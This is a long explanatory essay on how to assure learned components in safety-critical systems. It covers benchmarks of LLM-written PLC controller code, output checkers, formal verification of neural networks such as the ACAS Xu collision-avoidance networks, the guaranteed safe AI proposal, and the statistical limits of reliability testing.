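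An early system of this kind, LLM4PLC, raised the pass rate of its programs from 47 to 72 percent by adding grammar checkers, compilers and model checkers, according to the survey *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). Later experiments used newer models and judged the programs in different ways. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA, tested its own system with a model checker that the system could not use while writing the code. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran each program beside a reference program and compared all outputs after every scan. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected the programs to a simulated plant in which grippers take time to close and workpieces can be left behind.

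| Experiment | Condition for success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues, 117 tasks | Model checker confirms at least 80% of the properties | 72.6% on average over seven models; 82.1% with GPT-5.5 |
| Chen and colleagues, 301 tasks | Every output matches the reference after every scan | 72.1% over eight models and four methods |
| Kim and colleagues, 100 tasks | Simulated plant reaches its goal in time and in the right order | GPT-5.5 alone: 84.0% on easy tasks, 84.1% on medium, 24.5% on hard |

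These rates are too low for anyone to install the code unchecked, and some of them are misleading. Tu and colleagues' 117 tasks have 607 properties, or about five each. A program with five properties can therefore violate one and still count as a success, and for the mixer that could be the guard door property. Their measure is too strict in another respect, because it counts a property as failed when the model checker's result is inconclusive.

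In Kim and colleagues' hard tasks, independent jobs share equipment, so the program has to keep them from interfering with each other. GPT-5.5's programs violated a safety constraint in 65 percent of the hard cases that involved moving devices into position and in 32 percent of those that involved handling material. Across all tasks, its programs violated no safety constraint but failed to do the job in 289 of 1,419 cases, and in 16 cases they did the job but violated a constraint.

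More elaborate methods have helped in some experiments. Tu and colleagues' system averaged 72.6 percent, against 55.3 percent for the same models without its tools and instructions. Chen and colleagues raised the success rate from 74.6 to 83.3 percent by generating several programs, repairing those that did not compile and choosing among them with tests that a model had written separately. But when Kim and colleagues adapted four such methods, including Tu and colleagues' system, to their simulated plant, they found no consistent improvement over GPT-5.5 alone. They used limited budgets and a different setting from the original experiments, so this doesn't refute the earlier gains, but a buyer should not count on similar gains on a different machine.

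How a study judges outputs matters as much as the rate it reports. Chen and colleagues could compare outputs with a correct program, but an engineer who needs new code doesn't have one, so the oracle is again missing. Real projects can check code against properties and a simulated plant, but somebody has to write them.

### Why two possible answers can be too many

A pedestrian detector in a car decides whether a person is present in each part of the image. Both possible answers are known, but at run time the car has no criterion for checking which one is right, so a finite list of outputs is not enough to make the solution set closed.

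Nobody can write a rule for what a person looks like in pixels, just as nobody can for the rails in the track detector's pictures, so there is nothing from which to build a checker. *Formal methods + AI*, an article by Galois, a company that specialises in mathematical proofs about software, points out that machine learning does best exactly where people lack a good description of the problem. For a power dispatch, by contrast, a learned component is a fast alternative to a known method.

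A developer can still measure how often the detector is right, because people can label recorded pictures afterwards. Those labels are an oracle, but they come far too late for a moving car to use. Engineers can also prove some properties of the network, such as that small changes in brightness do not alter its answer, but such a proof doesn't establish that the answer was correct.

A program can partly check a pedestrian detector's answers, for example by rejecting a "pedestrian" who is five metres tall or who moves 20 metres between two pictures. These rules catch some false alarms but do little about misses. A detection gives other sensors a place to examine, but when the detector finds nobody, it has no evidence comparable to the ring of transmitters to show that the road is empty.

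The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2024 review of gaps in its rules also named the missing oracle as a way AI can fail, according to Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) in *GURU*.

### Driving decisions and diagnosis

Even if a driverless car detected everything around it perfectly, the question of what it should do next would remain open. Traffic law provides some criteria, such as speed limits and red lights. But a car can obey every rule and still make a bad decision, for instance by braking hard for a plastic bag with a lorry close behind. It may also be right to cross a solid line to get past a broken-down van. Often several decisions are acceptable, and which ones are acceptable depends on what other people are about to do. This is one reason driverless cars are also hard to test.

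Medical diagnosis is open for a different reason. The patient usually has a definite illness, so a right answer exists, but it may come from a biopsy a week later, from the course of the disease, or never. A doctor who can wait for the biopsy can use it to check the proposed diagnosis, but a doctor whose patient may be having a heart attack has to act before any test can confirm it. Whether the same question can be checked therefore depends on how much time there is before a wrong answer does harm.

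Open tasks often contain closed parts. No program can confirm that a drug is the best choice for a patient, but a simple one can compare the proposed dose with the maximum for the patient's weight and look for known allergies. This would catch some of the most dangerous errors, but calling a prescription that passes "checked" can mislead, because it may still be for the wrong disease.

### What a check can miss

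The dispatch of 180 MW from A and 120 MW from B passed the check in the example. If the line from A to C failed, all 300 MW would have to reach the town over the line from B, which can carry only 170 MW. Grid operators therefore also require that a dispatch survive the loss of any single line. No dispatch in the example meets this requirement, so the town would have to use less power or get another line. The component and the checker both worked as their designers intended, but the original criterion did not cover line failures. This is a failure of validation, and a better checker would not have found it.

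Criteria for controller code are also hard to get right. Tu and colleagues took 117 tasks from an earlier benchmark, and before they used them, PLC engineers reviewed the criteria and found defects in 43 of the tasks. The reviewers corrected wrong constants, contradictions and properties that any program would satisfy. If benchmark writers make mistakes in more than a third of their tasks, a factory's engineers will probably make some too.

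The worst case is when the answer and the criterion for checking it contain the same mistake. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, a language model wrote both a program for handing a workpiece to a receiving device and the properties for checking that program. Both required the receiver to confirm that it had the workpiece before the program released it, but in the plant the receiver could confirm this only after the release. The program passed its check and then waited forever. Here the mistake only stopped the work, but a similar one could start a machine too early, and the program would again pass its check.

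A correct criterion also depends on a correct model of the physical world. Suppose the reactance of the line from B to C, meaning its opposition to alternating current, is twice what the operator's records show. For the dispatch of 180 and 120 MW, the checker still calculates 160 MW on the line from A to C, but the real flow would be 195 MW, well above the limit. The simplified equations also ignore voltage, which can become too low even when every line is within its limit. Grosvenor and colleagues, who work for the company that develops the GURU system, report that it raised the share of airflow simulations that converged, or settled on a stable result, from under 1 percent to 74 percent for 100 aircraft shapes it had not seen before. Convergence is easy to check, but a converged simulation can still be wrong about the real aircraft.

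Checking a program's outputs too rarely can miss errors. Chen and colleagues describe a program GPT-4o wrote for a shift register, a row of four stored bits that move along one place at a time. Shifting a 0 into 1111 should give 0111, but the program copied the 0 into every place and produced 0000. Two scans later a reset made all the bits 0 anyway, so the error disappeared. A machine would have received wrong commands in the meantime. Among 157 programs with faulty behaviour, checking the outputs every fifth scan missed 34, and checking only at the end missed 98.

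Finally, a check can be too slow. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with a method called Agents4PLC, the model checker ran out of time on 69 of 100 tasks. More time may not help much. They reran 63 unfinished checks from another method with a five-minute limit, and only two finished. Tu and colleagues' model checker could not settle any of 174 properties in programs that used a common type of timer, and timers are widely used in industrial control.

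An unfinished check must count as a rejection. Kim and colleagues ran, in the simulated plant, the programs from the 69 tasks whose checks didn't finish, and the programs violated a safety constraint in 85 of 354 cases. For the 11 tasks in which the model checker confirmed every property, the programs succeeded in 37 of 40 cases and violated no safety constraint. Those tasks may have been easier, so the difference may not be due entirely to the check, but an engineer would want to know which group a program belongs to.

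### Trying again until something passes

A check allows a component to be wrong more often, but the benefit shrinks if a factory discards rejected programs and asks for new ones until one passes. Suppose the checker accepts every correct program and one in 1,000 faulty ones. If the model is right four times out of five, about one accepted program in 4,000 is faulty. If the model is right once in 100 attempts, it produces 99 faulty programs for each correct one, and about 9 percent of the accepted programs are faulty. So the component's accuracy still matters unless the checker is perfect. Hard tasks will need the most attempts, so engineers should record how many attempts each accepted program took.

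### When an AI tool may not need qualification

A related question in aviation is whether the software tools that engineers use on the ground are dependable enough for safety-related jobs. Showing that they are is called tool qualification, and it could be very difficult for an AI tool whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) wrote that a tool may not require qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs. If they rely on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper presents this approach for discussion and is not binding. The approach covers tools that approved organisations use, such as a program that drafts maintenance documents, and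 does not exempt a learned component on board an aircraft.

The principle is sensible, and the experiments with controller code show how strictly "fully" and "independently" must be read. Verification isn't full if the model checker confirms only 80 percent of the properties or runs out of time, and it isn't independent if the same language model writes both the code and the properties. Asking the model how sure it is isn't enough either. Grosvenor and colleagues argue that a model's confidence has all the same blind spots as the model, which can be confidently wrong in conditions it has never encountered. In their system, learned models propose actions, a separate set of rules checks them against hard limits, and a validated physical model makes the decision.

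An organisation that takes this approach shifts effort from the tool to verifying its output. This is worthwhile when a small, well-understood checker can do the verification, as with the power dispatch. But the AI tool may save little when an engineer has to read every line of a long program as carefully as if they were writing it.

### Tolerance and checkability together

The table below rates failure tolerance as if there were no checker. A good checker allows a component to make more errors, so including it in the tolerance estimate would count it twice.

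| | Closed solution set | Open solution set |
|---|---|---|
| **High tolerance** | *Cooling settings for an office building.* Reject settings outside the equipment's limits and correct the others from temperature readings. | *Maintenance predictions in addition to regular inspections.* Keep the inspections and track how many faults the predictions miss. |
| **Low tolerance** | *Power dispatch; controller code for a machine with a guard door.* Use only answers that an independent checker has accepted, and have a fallback for the rest. | *Pedestrian detection in a driverless car.* Gather strong evidence about the component itself and limit the harm by other means, or do not use it. |

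The solution set for the cooling settings is closed only with respect to temperature safety. No simple check can show whether a setting uses the least electricity, but failing to find that setting would only raise the electricity bill.

The dispatch and the controller code depend on their checkers. If a checker is the only safeguard against an accident caused by a wrong answer, engineers have to develop it to the integrity level that the function requires. They can do this because the checker is ordinary software with a specification. The learned component needs to be good enough that the fallback isn't constantly in use. The case for the code is weaker because people have to write new properties to check for each machine, whereas the network equations are the same for every dispatch. However, engineers can check the code for days before the machine runs.

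The maintenance predictions move down to join pedestrian detection if the airline uses them to justify fewer inspections. A diagnostic program can move in the same way. If it offers a second opinion to a doctor who examines every patient anyway, a miss leaves the patient no worse off, unless the program's answer makes the doctor less attentive. If it decides which patients a doctor sees, a miss may go unnoticed until the patient is seriously ill.

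Pedestrian detection calls for the most work, because the system can neither tolerate the component's mistakes nor rely on a checker to catch them. Engineers can sometimes move a use out of this cell by changing the system around it, for example by having a shuttle drive at walking pace behind a barrier.

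## Proving properties of a neural network

No checker can test a pedestrian detector's answers one at a time, so engineers need evidence about the detector itself. The strongest evidence would be a mathematical proof that it behaves acceptably for every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody has tried. Computer scientists call the search for such proofs formal verification, and chip designers use it routinely.

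*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes a verifier as a program with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. The verifier reports whether the property holds and, if it doesn't, usually gives a counterexample, a concrete case in which the system violates the property. For the mixer with the guard door, the system was the two-line program, the environment was every combination of buttons and door, and the property was that the motor stays off while the door is open. Verifiers for neural networks often return "unknown" because they run out of time or their method is too coarse.

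A proof holds only for the environment that engineers have modelled. They can make the model broad enough to cover more situations than will ever arise, but Seshia and colleagues point out that for a car in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables. If the model lets other drivers do anything, a collision is always possible, and the verifier returns counterexamples that would never occur on a real road.

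The two most common kinds of property are reachability and local robustness. A reachability property concerns the set of outputs, or later states, that a system can reach from a given set of starting points. The system is safe if this set contains nothing dangerous. A classifier f is locally robust at an input x₀ with radius ε if f(x) = f(x₀) for every x whose values each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. For an image, this means that changing the brightness of any or all pixels by up to ε each, in any combination, doesn't change the answer. The definition doesn't require f(x₀) to be correct, so a network that misclassifies a pedestrian as a shadow can still be locally robust at that image.

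### A proof by hand

Many neural networks are made of ReLU neurons. Such a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 if it is not, which mathematicians write as max(0, z). A very small network could have two of them:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Tests cannot prove this, because there are infinitely many inputs.

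The simplest method calculates a range for each quantity in turn. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and their sum y lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove that y stays below 1.5. The method allows for h₁ and h₂ both being 1, although one of them is always 0.

The engineer can fix this by splitting the problem into two cases by the sign of x₁ − x₂. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, h₂ is 0 and y equals x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, h₁ is 0 and y equals x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1. Within each case the network is a linear formula, so the bound is exact.

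A linear bound avoids the split. When z = x₁ − x₂ is between −1 and 1, h₁ = max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2, with equality at both ends. In the same way, h₂ is at most (1 − z)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels z and shows that y is at most 1. Linear bounds like these capture how neurons depend on each other, and the best current verifiers rely on them. They are only approximations, though. When x₁ and x₂ are equal, y is 0, but this bound still allows 1.

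A third way is to split the input range. If x₁ is at most 0.5, then h₁ is at most 0.5 and y is at most 1.5. If x₁ is at least 0.5, then h₂ is at most 0.5 and y is again at most 1.5, so one split is enough to prove the property.

*On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, distinguishes complete methods, which give a definite answer given enough time, from incomplete ones, which scale to larger networks but can raise false alarms. The plain range calculation is incomplete, and splitting on every neuron is complete.

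### Why the number of cases can explode

Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ combinations. For 300 neurons that is about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid checking most of these combinations individually. If the bounds on a neuron's input show that it is always on or always off in the region of interest, the verifier doesn't need to consider both cases. For the remaining neurons, branch and bound splits one neuron into its on and off cases, calculates new bounds for each, and keeps splitting only where the bounds are still too loose to prove the property.

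This often works, but nobody expects it to work every time, because a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every instance of 3-SAT. This puzzle asks whether any choice of yes-or-no values satisfies a long list of conditions, and computer scientists have looked for decades for a method that solves every instance quickly without finding one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) includes a benchmark that turns random 3-SAT instances into networks with a single hidden layer. These instances have at most 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them, so verification can succeed on particular networks even if no method is fast on every network.

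Splitting up the inputs also has a limit, because the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 pieces, but doing the same for the 3,072 colour values in a 32-by-32-pixel image gives 2³⁰⁷² pieces, a number with more than 900 digits.

### Aircraft that warn each other off

The best-known networks in this field come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a large table. Researchers then proposed replacing the table with 45 neural networks, each with five inputs, that together take up about a thousandth of the space.

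The system chooses one of the 45 networks based on its previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the two aircraft are at the same height, which has nine. The chosen network receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It has six layers of 50 neurons and calculates a score for each of five options: do nothing, turn left weakly or strongly, or turn right weakly or strongly. The system then advises the option with the lowest score.

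Engineers can interpret these inputs, unlike pixels, so they can specify what the networks should do. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published ten such properties together with Reluplex, a verifier that extends a standard algorithm for linear constraints to ReLU neurons and delays splitting them into active and inactive cases for as long as possible. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) paraphrases one property as requiring the network to advise a strong right turn when another aircraft approaches from the left. Another property requires it to advise some turn when the other aircraft is straight ahead and coming closer.

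Researchers usually check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 questions. Each originally took seconds to days to answer, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools answered all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved that the property holds in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. A counterexample here is advice that the property forbids, which may or may not lead to a collision.

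### Proofs about one output and behaviour over time

The 139 proofs do not show that the aircraft will stay apart. Each proof covers a single run of one network, but in flight the system runs once a second and may change its advice each time. Suppose it advises a left turn of three degrees, then a right turn of three degrees a second later, then left again. Each output satisfies the property that the network must advise a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead, but the aircraft flies almost straight on towards the other one.

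To rule this out, engineers need a closed-loop analysis, which also models the movement of the aircraft and follows the system from one second to the next. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* did this for two open-source systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, and proved both safe. These systems only resemble early versions of the real ones, some of which were still in development and not public.

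Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the well-known 45 networks and reached the opposite result. They worked backwards from the accident, starting with every situation in which the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. They divided these situations into small groups and calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. They then ran the networks to find the earlier positions from which the system would have given the advice that led to the accident, and repeated the process second by second. If every backward path ended before the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 kilometres) apart, where the system is not yet active, no collision was possible. If a path reached that distance, they had found a complete route from normal flight to a collision.

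Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that the networks received only a limited number of different inputs. They could then prove properties of networks of any size or structure by running them on each input. Whenever the rounded system failed, they made the grid finer, until they found collisions that also happened when the original networks ran without rounding.

The analysis assumed easier conditions than a real system would face: the other aircraft flew straight at constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the aircraft using the system followed all advice immediately and exactly. Since the networks allow collisions even under these conditions, better sensors or faster pilots would not be enough to make them safe. However, the result concerns an early prototype and doesn't show that any later version of ACAS Xu has the same fault.

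With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, Bak and Tran could prove the rounded system safe. The proof covers only the rounded system, so the manufacturer would have to include the rounding in what it installs. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at the model's top speed, 1,200 feet per second each, would cross the danger zone in less than half a second, so they could do so between checks. According to Bak and Tran, known techniques can extend the analysis to the time between checks.

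Most research still concerns the network alone. Dolcetti and colleagues criticise this because a learned component in a physical system interacts with many other parts, each of which may need its own kind of verification.

### What current tools can prove

In the 2026 competition, 13 tools were tested on 3,373 questions in the main set of benchmarks, with a time limit for each question. The winner, α,β-CROWN, came from a team led from the University of Illinois. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It answered 3,164 questions, or 94 percent. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

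| Networks | Size | Property | Proved | Counterexample | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 neurons each | Ten rules for the advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 parameters | Small changes in sensor data, or more wear, have the expected effect | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Power dispatch | 4,000–680,000 parameters | Grid limits hold within a tolerance for loads near a known one | 62 | 6 | 1 |
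| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million parameters | Changed pixels do not change the answer | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 parameters | As above, for tiny changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million parameters | As above | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The power dispatch networks do the same kind of job as the component that proposed how much stations A and B should generate. A checker tests each dispatch when it arrives, whereas a proof can establish in advance that the network will stay within the limits for a whole range of loads. In this benchmark, however, the range lies close to one load for which a good dispatch is already known. The two safeguards are useful together because a proof would also show how rarely the checker has to reject a dispatch.

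What a verifier can prove depends on a network's structure as well as its size. The VGG-16 network has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but the winner answered every question about it and only 61.5 percent of those about the transformers. Transformers combine values in more complicated ways than ReLU networks do, which makes them harder to bound. The team behind α,β-CROWN compiled this benchmark and removed the easiest transformer questions, so its tool would probably have done better on an ordinary selection. However, these transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60 percent of pictures correctly. Today's language models are also transformers, and Dolcetti and colleagues note that they can have hundreds of billions of parameters. A proof about a model that large is out of reach for now, even if someone could say what to prove.

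The size of the input range matters at least as much. In a benchmark with an indoor robot's camera, the winner proved 93 of 100 properties, but the camera moves only about 0.01 mm or turns about 0.00025 degrees, far less than a camera on a train shakes.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained image classifiers with the best current methods. One of them classified 83.5 percent of the test pictures correctly, and for 66 percent α,β-CROWN also proved that the answer stays correct when every colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network trained to withstand 8 steps classified 57 percent correctly, with proofs for 35 percent. Neither network is reliable enough to drive a train, and even 8 steps is a slight change compared with the effect of dusk or snow.

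These proofs also cover only pictures close to ones the developers already have, and a new picture from the camera will almost certainly not be close enough to any of them. A verifier could check each new picture as it arrives, but the competition allows 100 seconds for many of these checks, and a car has only a fraction of a second.

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, concluded from such limits that developers should aim for statistical guarantees, which are proven upper limits on the probability of an error under expected conditions. They wrote that robustness proofs work only for networks with few neurons or when few of the inputs may vary. The result for VGG-16 suggests that this was too pessimistic. But they also argue that failures in learned models are so easy to find that a perfect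 model is unlikely in any real application. This is consistent with the results for the traffic sign networks. One of them classifies 96 percent of German signs correctly, but the competition produced 36 counterexamples and no proofs for the group.

### Mistakes in the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs and can give wrong answers. The organisers counted at least one wrong answer from eight of the 13 tools. The totals for those eight ranged from one for α,β-CROWN to 955 for a tool whose developer traced part of the problem to a late bug. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on that input, but there is no similarly easy check when a tool reports that a property holds.

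A high score on the transformer benchmark can be misleading. A tool called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 properties, compared with the winner's 123. The benchmark's creators had removed nearly all the pictures for which they could find a counterexample, so they warn that the benchmark may fail to expose a faulty verifier. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect score needs independent confirmation.

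Many verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round the results. An input very close to the limit can therefore violate the property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Engineers who rely on a proof should leave a margin for rounding error.

The organisers want to require proofs that a separate program can check, and researchers have begun to build tools that produce them. Such a proof would be a witness, like the ring of transmitters, so engineers would no longer have to trust the verifier.

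### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach from small networks to the most capable AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 proposal by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Seshia, has three parts that correspond closely to the verifier's three inputs. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a probability, such as an upper limit on the chance of an accident. The world model must also represent what its builders do not know.

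An AI system could deliver a design, a program or a plan of action together with a proof that the result is safe, and a small trusted program would check the proof before anyone used the result. This approach doesn't depend on analysing billions of weights. It extends the idea of checking single answers to answers that affect the physical world.

Critics mostly accept the logic of such proofs but doubt the world model they rely on. To prove that a new chemical plant cannot injure anyone, its designers would need a model of every relevant reaction, of how the pipes corrode and of what a tired maintenance crew might do. Biological systems are even harder to model. Supporters reply that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, and that each engineering discipline has formal models and design rules backed by extensive experimental evidence. Critics answer that knowing the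 laws does not mean being able to calculate with them. Nobody can work out from quantum theory alone how water freezes under high pressure, and engineers use approximations that suit one purpose, then add a margin for what the approximations miss.

The critics have the stronger argument, at least for open environments such as roads. Even a proof that every brake valve at Lac-Mégantic met its specification would not have kept the train from rolling away, because the description of the environment was incomplete.

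Supporters have a stronger argument when they say that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems that are possible to verify. For example, a railway is easier to model if it has fences and no level crossings. Seshia and colleagues propose working out which assumptions about the environment a proof needs, and choosing ones that the system can monitor while it runs. If an assumption fails, a trusted controller can take over. They reported success only in simple cases, and the method cannot help when no sensor would detect that an assumption has failed.

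Supporters also expect AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and there is some evidence for this. Developers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, write the code for their tool Vibecheck over two months. Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition, answering 3,108 questions, 56 fewer than the winner, and none of its answers counted as wrong. This shows that AI can speed up the building of verifiers, but it does not make the world models any more accurate.

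Researchers have so far proved much less about whole physical systems than the proposal aims for. One benchmark in the competition contains safety certificates for simple control tasks with two to six variables, such as positions and speeds. Each certificate defines a set of safe states, and the verifier has to prove that a system starting anywhere in the set will still be in it one step later. If that holds for one step, it holds for every later step too. Three tools settled all 12 cases, six with a proof and six with a counterexample.

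Another benchmark uses a controller that keeps a small drone stable. The verifier has to prove that a quantity similar to the energy of a ball rolling into a bowl always falls. Although the network has just 275 parameters, only two tools answered all 80 questions, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The benchmark simulates the drone's movements with a second small network that learned to imitate the equations of flight, so how well a proof applies to a real drone depends on how accurate that network is.

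Cameras are the hardest sensors to include in a proof, because someone has to describe what they will record. For a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, researchers trained another network to generate the camera's pictures. The generator needs only the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. With these four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, nine tools answered all 60 questions about the controller, 59 of them with a proof. The proofs cover every picture the generator can produce from inputs in the tested ranges, but real pictures, such as those of a wet taxiway at dusk, may not look like any of them.

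## What testing and operating experience can show

Proofs about a pedestrian detector cover only images very close to ones the developers have, so most of the evidence has to come from testing. Developers run the detector under realistic conditions, count its failures and estimate how often it will fail in service. This works well for modest reliability targets, but stricter targets require longer tests.

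### How long a test has to run

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of p per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is then e^(−pt). If an engineer tests it for t hours and sees no failure, either the true rate is below p or the engineer was lucky. The engineer decides how much luck to allow for, say a = 5 percent, and tests until e^(−pt) has fallen to a. Solving for t gives

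t = ln(1/a) / p

An engineer who wants 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 hours needs about 3,000 hours without a failure, because ln(1/a) is about 3 when a is 5 percent. The same formula works for demands, so a shutdown function that is allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands needs about 3,000 demands without a failure.

| Aviation's limit for a failure condition | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time with one system | Time with 1,000 systems |
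|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| Major: 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| Hazardous: 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| Catastrophic: 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

These figures assume that nothing fails. If the system fails once during the strictest test, the engineer needs about 4.7 billion hours in total. If someone then repairs the fault, the hours before the repair were run on a different system from the one that goes into service. A simulator can run faster than real time, but the result then also depends on the simulator's accuracy.

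Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in the early 1990s that experiments cannot establish failure rates this low for flight software. They also concluded that engineers could not avoid the problem by having separate teams write several versions of a program and multiplying the versions' failure probabilities. Engineers would first have to show that the versions fail independently, which would take just as much testing.

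In 1993, reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked how likely a system that has run for n hours without failing is to run for m more. If the engineer knows nothing else about the system, a standard calculation puts the probability at n/(n + m). The chance of another n hours without a failure is therefore 50–50, as Bloomfield and Rushby also point out. A 50–50 chance of a billion hours of service without a failure would require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 115,000 years.

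This limit applies to conventional flight software as well as to machine learning. Aviation meets its target because engineers have reasons besides test results to trust the software.

### Adding what engineers already know

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method for combining those reasons with testing, called conservative Bayesian inference. The engineers start with their confidence, before the test, that the system contains no dangerous fault. Suppose careful design, review and proof have made them 95 percent confident. That leaves a 5 percent chance of a dangerous fault. Nobody knows how often such a fault would cause a failure, so the method conservatively assumes the rate that makes the prediction worst.

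A fault that causes frequent failures would probably have appeared in the test, and one that causes very rare failures will probably stay hidden in service too. The worst case lies in between. If x is the probability that the fault stays hidden for the whole test, then for a period of service ten times as long as the test, the chance of no failure is

(0.95 + 0.05 × x¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05 × x)

The power is 11 because the test and the service together last eleven times as long as the test. The fraction is smallest, at 96 percent, when x is about 0.78. Bloomfield and Rushby give the rule of thumb that after n hours without a failure, the engineers can expect another 10n hours without one. Without any prior knowledge, the chance of running those 10n hours without a failure would be n/(n + 10n), or 9 percent.

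They combine this rule with staged deployment, which they call bootstrapping. An aircraft type may need assurance for a billion hours over its lifetime, but only a few aircraft fly in the first year. If those aircraft fly 100,000 hours, 10,000 hours of testing is enough, and ten test systems could complete it in six weeks. The first year's experience then supports up to a million hours in the next stage, and so on.

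The method is sensible, but most of the assurance comes from the prior confidence. In the example, the engineers were 95 percent sure before the test that the system would never fail, and the test added little more than one percentage point. If they had started at 50 percent, the same test would give a 60 percent chance of no failure in the next 100,000 hours, and if they had started at 10 percent, it would give a 16 percent chance. The result is also weaker than a measured rate of one failure per billion hours. At that rate, the chance of a failure in 100,000 hours would be 0.01 percent, whereas the method can only guarantee that it is below about 4 percent.

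Bloomfield and Rushby think that learned components may not qualify for the method, because conventional assurance cannot supply the prior confidence it needs. The developers of a pedestrian detector, for example, already know that it makes mistakes, so their prior confidence that it has no faults is zero, and no test can raise it. They could start instead from a belief that the error rate is below some limit, but they would need evidence for that belief, and for a learned component most of it would come from testing. The method may still work for a conventional safeguard placed around the component.

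### A proposal for statistical certificates

Some researchers want to certify learned components from test samples alone. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority set an acceptable failure probability and a range of conditions, such as glare or sensor noise. The developer would then show by sampling that the network's failure probability stays below that limit.

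The proposal uses two existing tools. RoMA takes a picture that the network classifies correctly, makes many slightly altered copies and records the network's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer for each. It fits a bell curve to these values and uses the curve to calculate how often an alteration would cause an error. gRoMA repeats this for many pictures of one category, such as pedestrians, and averages the results. It then adds a safety margin based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent measurements between 0 and 1 is likely to be from the true value.

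A test needs n = ln(1/a) / (2δ²) samples for a margin of δ at confidence 1 − a. Levy and Perl use the example of a one-in-a-billion failure probability and 99 percent confidence. They write that the developer can calculate the sample size in advance, but they don't give it. By this formula it is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take 73 years to test at a billion samples a second.

A test that found no failures would need about 4.6 × 10⁹ samples (ln(100) / 10⁻⁹), which is 500 million times fewer than Hoeffding's inequality requires. The inequality requires more because it holds for any average and does not use the fact that failures are rare. Levy and Perl acknowledge that it is very conservative and may lead developers to abandon networks that are safe enough.

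The proposal has other problems that a better inequality would not fix. Its case study is an automatic emergency brake that may fail at most once in a billion operating hours, but the tools estimate the probability of failure per altered picture. If the camera delivers ten independent pictures a second, that is 36,000 an hour, and even the test that needs fewer samples would require about 1.7 × 10¹⁴.

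The bell curve is also hard to trust at such low probabilities. A one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the middle of the curve, and a few thousand samples contain almost nothing beyond four. Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates for the ACAS Xu networks differed from exact calculations by less than 1 percent. If they mean percentage points, as in their other comparison, the difference could be up to ten million times the limit.

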